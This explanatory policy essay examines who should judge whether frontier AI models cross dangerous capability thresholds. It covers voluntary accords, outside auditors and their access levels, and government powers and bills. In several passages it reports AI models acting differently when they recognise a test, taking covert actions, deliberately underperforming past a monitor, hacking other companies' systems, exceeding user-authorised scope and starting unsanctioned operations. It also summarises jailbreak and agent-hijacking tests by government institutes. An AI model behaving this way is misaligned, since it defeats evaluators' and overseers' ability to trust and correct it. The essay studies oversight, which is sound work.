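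1. Internal controls to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
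4. An independent committee of the board to oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

None of the four layers mentions a capability threshold, so these terms still leave the developer to determine whether a model has reached one. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as the company intended, not whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a pathogen. A company could pass the audit with excellent monitoring and still set its thresholds too high. The reports go to the board, and none of the layers requires the company to show them to the public or a government agency. According to AP, the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

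The administration has since added deadlines. Officials met the six companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they don't determine how good the controls have to be.

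### What happens if a company breaks its promise

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, and said he would name someone to oversee it. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and three other officials including Ferguson, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to Baker Botts, the force is also considering whether existing liability law can hold AI companies to account.

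*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, offers the best defence of the arrangement. A company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC can act against deception. The auditor's work would also help a court tell recklessness from a genuine accident. Companies can choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any, which avoids some of the usual drawbacks of regulating in advance.

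The threat from the FTC has some substance. In July 2026 the agency published what Moriarty calls a "fairly aggressive" theory of its power to police deception by AI models, although the theory dealt with accuracy and bias, not dangerous capabilities. The agency also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, which would give officials some of the internal evidence that companies don't disclose voluntarily.

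But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise. The Cato Institute itself asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. If companies expect lawsuits over broken promises, their lawyers will probably advise them to promise less or to use vaguer wording, which would make the published frameworks less useful to everyone else.

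The think tank also worries about the government having too much freedom. The Accord sets no limits on the sanctions officials might use, and the commentary gives export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of a de facto ban. Companies that did not sign the Accord are not bound by it and had no say in its terms. There were similar complaints in August, when the White House called in the leading companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the resulting rulebook private and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. This secrecy also makes it difficult for the public to hold companies to the rules.

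Antitrust law is another obstacle. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If a company wants to hold back a dangerous model only if its competitors do the same, its lawyers may not let it ask them whether they will.

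### The conflict of interest

The main objection to leaving the decision with the developer is that the developer holds the evidence, writes the rule and gains from the answer. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, criticized the Accord, calling big tech's self-regulation "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

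The objection applies even if everyone involved is sincere. A determination involves many small judgements, such as how to count refusals, how long to let the model work and how many experts to use for comparison. If each is slightly biased towards the answer that lets the company carry on, the total error could be large.

Supporters can answer that a company has every reason to get the answer right, because causing a catastrophe would ruin it. That is true up to a point, but much of the harm from a biological attack or a large cyberattack would fall on people with no stake in the company. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made this point to AP about the Accord. He argued that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change to the competitive race that drives unsafe decisions.

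### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy is a good test of how far a voluntary promise can hold under competition. Its original framework was best known for the promise to pause development if protections fell behind.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on regular risk reports and on roadmaps for the company's safety work.

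Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company stops and its competitors don't, the dangerous systems get built anyway, and the careful company has less influence over how they're built. A strict rule would also have depended on assessments that Anthropic found too subjective.

Critics had expected something like this. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had told Transformer that companies would probably break their safety policies, "at least in spirit", if AI became very risky within a few years. She thought they would not have time to prepare suitable protections. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, had noted that Anthropic had no plan to reach the security it would need by the date when its chief executive expected human-level AI.

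The new condition commits Anthropic to pause only if it has a significant lead, so it gives the least protection in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also decides whether its lead is significant.

The change has some merit, though. Under the old rule, admitting that a model had reached a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so its staff had a strong reason to conclude that the model hadn't. A milder consequence makes it easier for them to judge honestly. Anthropic also made the change publicly, so anyone could compare the versions and see what it had given up, but outsiders couldn't stop it. I therefore think version 3.0 is strong evidence that a voluntary promise can fail under competition, and much weaker evidence that Anthropic misjudges its own models.

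### Decisions that cost the developer something

Companies sometimes reach judgments that go against their own interests, so conflicts of interest don't always decide the outcome. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, in addition to the internal work it had stopped on Astra. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it placed Astra at the Critical level, although the public evidence was thin enough that it could probably have argued for a lower one.

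That determination harmed OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company still began releasing Astra in restricted form two days later. It lost some sales and convenience but kept its product.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example, because OpenAI gave up a public release it had planned for October. The company dropped the launch after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The news came out on 28 September. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", as AP reported.

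No law required OpenAI to run those tests or to act on the results, so the case counts in favour of developer judgement. However, it concerned the model's behaviour, not whether the model had reached a capability threshold. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July and the White House meeting was a day away. A supporter could reasonably say that the system should work this way, with reputation and the threat of liability pushing a company towards caution, but that caution may fade once the company is getting less attention.

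It is also hard to know how typical these cases are. A company has good reason to publicize a decision to withhold a model, but little reason to announce that it went ahead after seeing borderline evidence. The number of models that developers have held back therefore doesn't show how many others they should have held back.

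## The case for outside evaluators with deep access

Several organisations that test or audit AI models want someone outside the developer to examine the evidence behind its determinations. They include METR; Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models; Transluce, a research lab; and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which advocates independent audits of AI companies. Broadly, they think a determination should be believed only if people without a stake in it have seen the evidence.

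*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Brundage works at AVERI, and his co-authors include staff of the other three organisations, although signing the paper did not commit them or their employers to every claim in it. The paper argues that companies would not solve the problem by publishing more, because many of the details that matter are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Other industries handle this by letting independent auditors read confidential material and publish their conclusions. The paper also warns against letting companies certify themselves, citing Boeing, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns before the 737 MAX crashes.

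These proposals mostly leave the developer to decide whether a system has reached a threshold. Auditors would check the company's claims, run their own tests and report what they found, but they could not overrule the company's decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators take any serious problem the company ignores to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

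### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access to fill this gap. They match the levels to three standards in the Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes), but accept that the Code can be read in other ways.

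At Access Level 1, evaluators have black-box access, which means they can question the model and read its answers but can't see its internals. They also get checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning and the ability to turn off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The company describes its training data in broad terms and states whether any of its own tests gave conflicting results. This access lets evaluators find abilities that emerge under ordinary prompting, and usually lets them tell a refusal from a real inability. They may miss abilities that take more skill to elicit, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Nobody can try every prompt, so a reassuring result partly depends on which prompts the evaluators thought of. They also have to trust what the company tells them about its own tests.

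Access Level 2 adds grey-box access, a partial view of the model's internals. Evaluators can see how likely the model is to choose each possible next word, so they can estimate how often it would answer correctly without repeating each question as many times. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. The company explains in detail how it ran its tests, which helps evaluators spot weak methods. But evaluators still don't see the company's full test reports or transcripts, and they learn no more about the training data than at Level 1.

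At Access Level 3, evaluators have white-box access. They can read and change the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and look for signs that it represents something internally that it doesn't say. They also get a detailed breakdown of the training data and the company's full test reports, with transcripts. With these, they could notice that the answers to a test were probably in the training data, or that the company had published only its most reassuring results. But these levels apply to one model at a time, so an evaluator with complete access to one model might never hear about a more capable one elsewhere in the company.

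Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest Level 1 access for minor updates, Level 2 for significant jumps in ability, and Level 3 when, for example, a company's decision to deploy a model with a large jump in ability depends on the results. A judgment about a model near an important threshold would often be such a case. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, but they considered Level 2 "clearly within reach".

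The benefit of each extra layer of access is less clear. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could see. More queries and a larger network mattered more than access to internals for estimating whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. In tests of detecting lies by four language models, the first layer of internal access was crucial and further layers added little. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the networks' training.

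None of these tasks measured a dangerous ability, so the study doesn't show how much access a biological evaluation needs. It does suggest that a company unwilling to show its model's internals could offer more queries and computing power instead. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues are more doubtful about such trades, arguing that backdoors, for example, would remain very hard to find with black-box access even if evaluators had the whole training dataset. An earlier experiment cited by Goyal and colleagues supports this skepticism. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

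### Models that recognise a test

Answers alone have also become less informative because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, introduced a benchmark to measure how reliably models do this and which tests they recognise most easily. A model that behaves well only when a task looks like a test will get good test results and may then act differently in use.

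Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with black-box access could not have run this experiment, because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

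Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition the model put into words. In a later analysis with a different tool, Anthropic found signs of recognition 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. These figures depend on the method, so none is a true rate for models in general. But an evaluator who relied on Mythos Preview's written reasoning would have missed most of the recognition that Anthropic found.

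Researchers disagree about how much this changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Another study it cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The o3 result may therefore not hold for other models.

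The argument is also weaker for capability thresholds than for Apollo Research's main concern, losing control of an AI system. Evaluators studying loss of control want to know what a model would choose to do, whereas a capability threshold is about what it can do. Recognising a biology test doesn't make a model worse at biology, so for the score to mislead, the model would also have to fail on purpose. Apollo Research reports that earlier models underperformed strategically in its experiments, and Astra did so on OpenAI's instructions, mostly without the monitor noticing. Neither result shows that a model has deliberately underperformed in a test that decided whether it had reached a threshold, but evaluators who see only answers would struggle to rule that out.

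Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the tests and Apollo expected that developing suitable experiments would take significant time. It had received its first checkpoint on 24 January 2026, twelve days before Anthropic released the model.

Apollo now asks for the model's unedited reasoning, permission to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to activations. Some companies can suppress internal signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tool. It thinks they should get whatever access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

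### What an audit would let a reader conclude

Readers of an evaluator's report also need to know how much the evaluator checked and how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

| Level | Length | What a reader could conclude from a good result | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Standard tests of this system found no glaring problem | Abilities that take skilled elicitation, and anything the company conceals |
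| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | The company ran the sampled tests as it described and followed its own release procedure | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company kept to agreed restrictions even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

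In a case like Astra's, an AAL-1 auditor could have tested the model's hacking skills and reported the results, much as Irregular did. An AAL-2 auditor would have had months to work, access to internal records and the chance to repeat some of OpenAI's tests. That auditor might have been able to tell readers whether OpenAI and Irregular meant the same thing by a "hardened" target, without naming the targets.

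The higher levels also cover more of the company. Auditors can be right about the system they examined and still mislead readers about the company's overall risk. They may approve a well-guarded public product while staff use an internal model with far wider permissions, or their findings may go out of date when the company gives the model a new tool. The paper therefore recommends that auditors assess the whole company and that their conclusions lapse when something important changes.

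Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. All of these sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at present, but think both might be ready in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

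At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Anyone who suspects that it is would need an audit at AAL-3 or above, which nobody can yet provide. Auditors also can't make a vague threshold precise. If a company's threshold depends on whether a model helps novices "significantly", an auditor can check the trials and the reasoning, but will also have to judge what counts as significant. That second opinion is still worth having from an auditor who gains nothing from the answer.

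### How long outsiders have had to test models

Outside testing before release began well before anyone proposed these levels. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI has given selected organisations early checkpoints since GPT-4, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with access to the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also asks outsiders to review its methods when repeating the work would be too expensive. Before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model through further training. Outside reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results, and OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. So outsiders can sometimes improve a company's evidence without running the experiments themselves.

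Evaluators who do run tests have usually had to work quickly. The Substack author miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. These are some of the more recent ones:

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time for testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
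| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo | A week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
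| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, from 2 to 9 April |

The list's author compiled it with the help of an AI model and checked only some of the entries. Many companies never disclosed how long their evaluators had. Some of the listed periods measure how long evaluators had access to the model, while others measure how long they spent working on it.

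Even so, most of these periods are far shorter than the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the Code of Practice gives as a minimum for most evaluations. METR's access to GPT-5 came closest, with the first checkpoint arriving on 10 July 2025, exactly four weeks before release, although it is unclear whether METR kept access throughout. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues include the same 20 days even in their lowest access level, Level 1, so most of these tests were too short to meet it. There is no sign of improvement in 2026, when SecureBio had only four days for Astra.

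A hurried test is more useful when it finds a dangerous ability than when it doesn't. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, and often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Any dangerous ability they do find is important for the company to know about, but if they find none, a longer test might still reveal one.

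### METR's pilot at four companies

In early 2026 METR piloted an approach that did not depend on a release date. It had planned since November 2025 to combine its assessments of individual companies into industry-wide reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March and looked at the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes.

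Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also provided confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR added its own tests and public sources, and sorted the evidence by whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. It then wrote a private report for each company and a single public report on all four. The companies decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose.

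No company had the right to approve that public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before it planned to publish and made minor edits in response to comments. This was more freedom than evaluators usually have. In 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its standard contracts, which require outside testers to get written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI says it uses this power to protect confidential information and check the facts.

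METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those operations highly resistant to being stopped. The pilot concerned what agents might do inside the companies, so it did not test any company's determination about, say, biological weapons.

The companies kept some control. Each could leave at any point before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have told anyone. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to the assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons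 between companies. It acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Readers of the public report still get a judgement that the companies could not veto, based on models and records that no other outsider had seen together. METR has kept publishing such work, including a November 2026 review of one section of an Anthropic risk report.

### Leaks, trade secrets, delay and too few evaluators

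An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it or let someone else get it, and notes on how to get past a company's safeguards would be valuable to an attacker. The 2026 attacks on METR show that evaluators are targets. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that evaluators don't need their own copy of a model. The company can keep it on its own servers and let evaluators run white-box tests through a controlled interface, with accounts that expire and logs of what they do. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that having evaluators work at the company's offices allows even stronger physical security.

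Technical solutions are less mature. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried secure hardware that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what companies have put in place. For now, supervised work on site is more realistic for the most sensitive material.

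Trade secrets can leak without a security breach. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models may unintentionally use that knowledge at the next. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. Merging companies in other industries face similar problems and often use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give them a conflict of interest. AI companies could also limit what evaluators take home and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues concede that on-site evaluators will probably come across more secrets than remote ones.

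Companies may also fear that evaluators will find something embarrassing or illegal. This fear deserves less sympathy, since finding such things is one reason to have an evaluation. The same paper recommends that evaluators keep editorial control, so that a company can remove sensitive details but can't cut a finding just because it looks bad.

Delay is a more practical objection. An evaluation may hold up a release, and the company may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluators test the wrong version. Company staff also have to supervise the work. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save some time, and deeper access can make tests quicker. Continuous assessment, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend, deals with more of the problem. Evaluators who already know the company's systems don't have to start again with each new model, and they can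 follow it while staff are using it internally. By the time Charnock and colleagues wrote, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis.

But continuous assessment takes far more of the evaluators' time, and there are already too few of them. They also lack common methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessments should work or how companies should act on the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field showing that auditors lacked shared standards, tools and legal protection.

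Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme, extra training for academics who already have many of the technical skills, and partnerships between specialist evaluators and large accounting or security firms. They also want strict independence rules, which would worsen the shortage because many of the best-qualified people have recently worked for an AI company or own shares in one. As a compromise, they would let such people do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

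This is the hardest of the four objections to answer. Other industries already have ways to protect secrets and schedule inspections, but nobody can quickly train hundreds of people to draw out the full abilities of a frontier model. Supporters can reduce the demand for these people. Brundage and colleagues suggest reserving AAL-2 for companies that have, for example, produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. That would probably cover only a handful of companies, but their models need the scarcest skills to test.

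## The case for governments that can demand the evidence and judge it

Outside evaluators can work inside an AI company only with its permission, and in METR's pilot each company could leave before agreeing to release its information. Some politicians and campaigners want a public authority that doesn't need the companies' permission. For example, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for compulsory incident reports and for government power to stop companies deploying catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

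Unlike a private evaluator, a government can punish a company that withholds evidence, compare records from rival companies, and use classified information about attackers. Comparing records might show that a failure each company treats as a one-off is happening at all of them. Classified information is useful because many thresholds depend on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, and intelligence agencies may know more about that than an AI company does. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

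Governments also answer to voters, unlike company chief executives. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

How much of this a government can do in practice depends on its legal powers, and these vary widely.

### What each law lets an authority see

| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Evidence the authority can get | Power over the company's decision |
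|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission able to enforce since August 2026 | Documents on request, a report on each model placed on the market, access to test the model | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 72 hours, a register of developers | None |
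| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal bill, introduced September 2025 | Code, training data and model weights on request | Would prohibit release by a developer that doesn't comply |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 | Reports from licensed verifiers, quarterly summaries, incident reports within 72 hours | Could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
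| American AI Security Act | Federal bill, introduced November 2026 | The model, with information on its training, tests and planned deployment, before release | Would generally make release depend on following the government's recommendations |

The European Commission has the widest powers already in force. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand a company's documents and evaluate a general-purpose model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine a company that refuses, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

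This comes close to a power to overrule a company's determination, because the Commission can keep a model off the European market even if the company has judged it to be below a threshold. But the Code of Practice lets companies define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so Commission staff who want to challenge a determination have to start from standards that the company set.

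California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require much less. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the two laws with the EU's rules and one federal bill. The state laws' provisions on internal use are nearly identical. Both require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models. Neither requires the test data, the details of the method or the raw incident logs, and neither sets up a way to check whether the summaries are accurate. An official who doubted a company's determination would have little to examine beyond the company's own account of it.

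New York requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials there will at least have a list of the companies. Illinois also has a frontier-safety law, SB 315. Two Californian bills from 2025 proposed that the state supervise the private organisations that examine AI models. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

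### The federal bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines both ideas. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations, and the largest developers would have to hire one. The verifiers could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. They would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not edit a report before the government saw it. They would also have to describe any important limit on their access.

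The government would see less than the verifiers. The Under Secretary would receive the verifiers' reports, reports of serious incidents and quarterly summaries on internal use. If a company published a document with redactions, it would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The bill is less clear about how much the government would see of the annual audits, in which a third party would check whether a company had followed its own framework. One clause would require the company to send the government a redacted audit report, but the general rule on redactions seems to entitle the government to the full report.

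The Under Secretary could influence determinations indirectly by setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including how companies identify their thresholds and test models against them. Those requirements could replace some of the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised. But the bill doesn't let the government declare that a particular model has reached a company's threshold.

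Its strongest power is the emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. A company that disobeyed an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

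A model can reach a capability threshold long before anyone could call a catastrophe imminent. Suppose a company wrongly decides that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen. Until someone tries to use the model to make one, the Secretary might struggle to show that the danger is "present or impending", as the bill requires. Verifiers could recommend changes earlier. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for this kind of verification and welcomed the bill, still asked for the government to have the power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, similarly said of outside testing in general that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

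Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would let the government step in earlier. He introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

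Of these proposals, Gottheimer's comes closest to giving the government the final decision on a dangerous capability. It would replace the voluntary arrangement in a presidential order of 2 June 2026. The order tells agencies to develop a framework under which developers can offer the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states that the framework doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

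None of the federal bills had become law by the start of December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. But Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The original would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats take control of both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

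### What the government institutes have found by invitation

Governments already test frontier models, but under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what two of them received and found. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI is the AI Security Institute.)

The US centre got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two previously unknown security flaws. The flaws looked useless at first because of OpenAI's other defences, but the testers combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. In some circumstances, the combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. It worked about half the time. OpenAI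 fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

The UK institute had deeper access. From May to August 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with these advantages over a real attacker:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- helpful-only models
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
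- the ability to have individual protections switched off

The institute's staff looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. OpenAI strengthened its defences after each round, and the institute tried again. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, including configuration errors that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user for doing the same.

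OpenAI wrote this account and had an interest in presenting the partnerships as a success. But it describes OpenAI's own mistakes, and Anthropic has reported similar work. Government researchers who tested the two companies' models found an array of previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

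The findings show that public bodies can have the skill to catch what a developer has missed. They are weaker evidence that those bodies would be better at determining whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because they concern flaws in safeguards. Anyone can confirm such a flaw by watching an attack work, but no similar demonstration settles whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. The US centre has also evaluated OpenAI's models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, but OpenAI gives no example of a determination that changed as a result.

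The institutes can't insist on any of this access. Under a voluntary agreement, a company can choose which model to share, how few days before release to share it, and which protections to switch off. Neither institute can demand incident logs or a list of unreleased models, or stop a release because of what it finds. The US centre's future also depends heavily on whichever administration is in office. H.R. 9363, a draft from the House Science Committee (2026), would legally require the Commerce Department to have a centre for AI security and innovation.

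Legal compulsion might also make companies less cooperative. OpenAI's engineers met the UK testers roughly every week and built special versions of the system for them. A company facing an investigator with legal powers may send its lawyers instead, who will hand over only what the law requires. Governments could reduce this problem by setting a legal minimum for what companies must provide and leaving them free to offer more, but they would need to keep the testers who work cooperatively with companies somewhat separate from the people who impose fines.

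### Models that never leave the company

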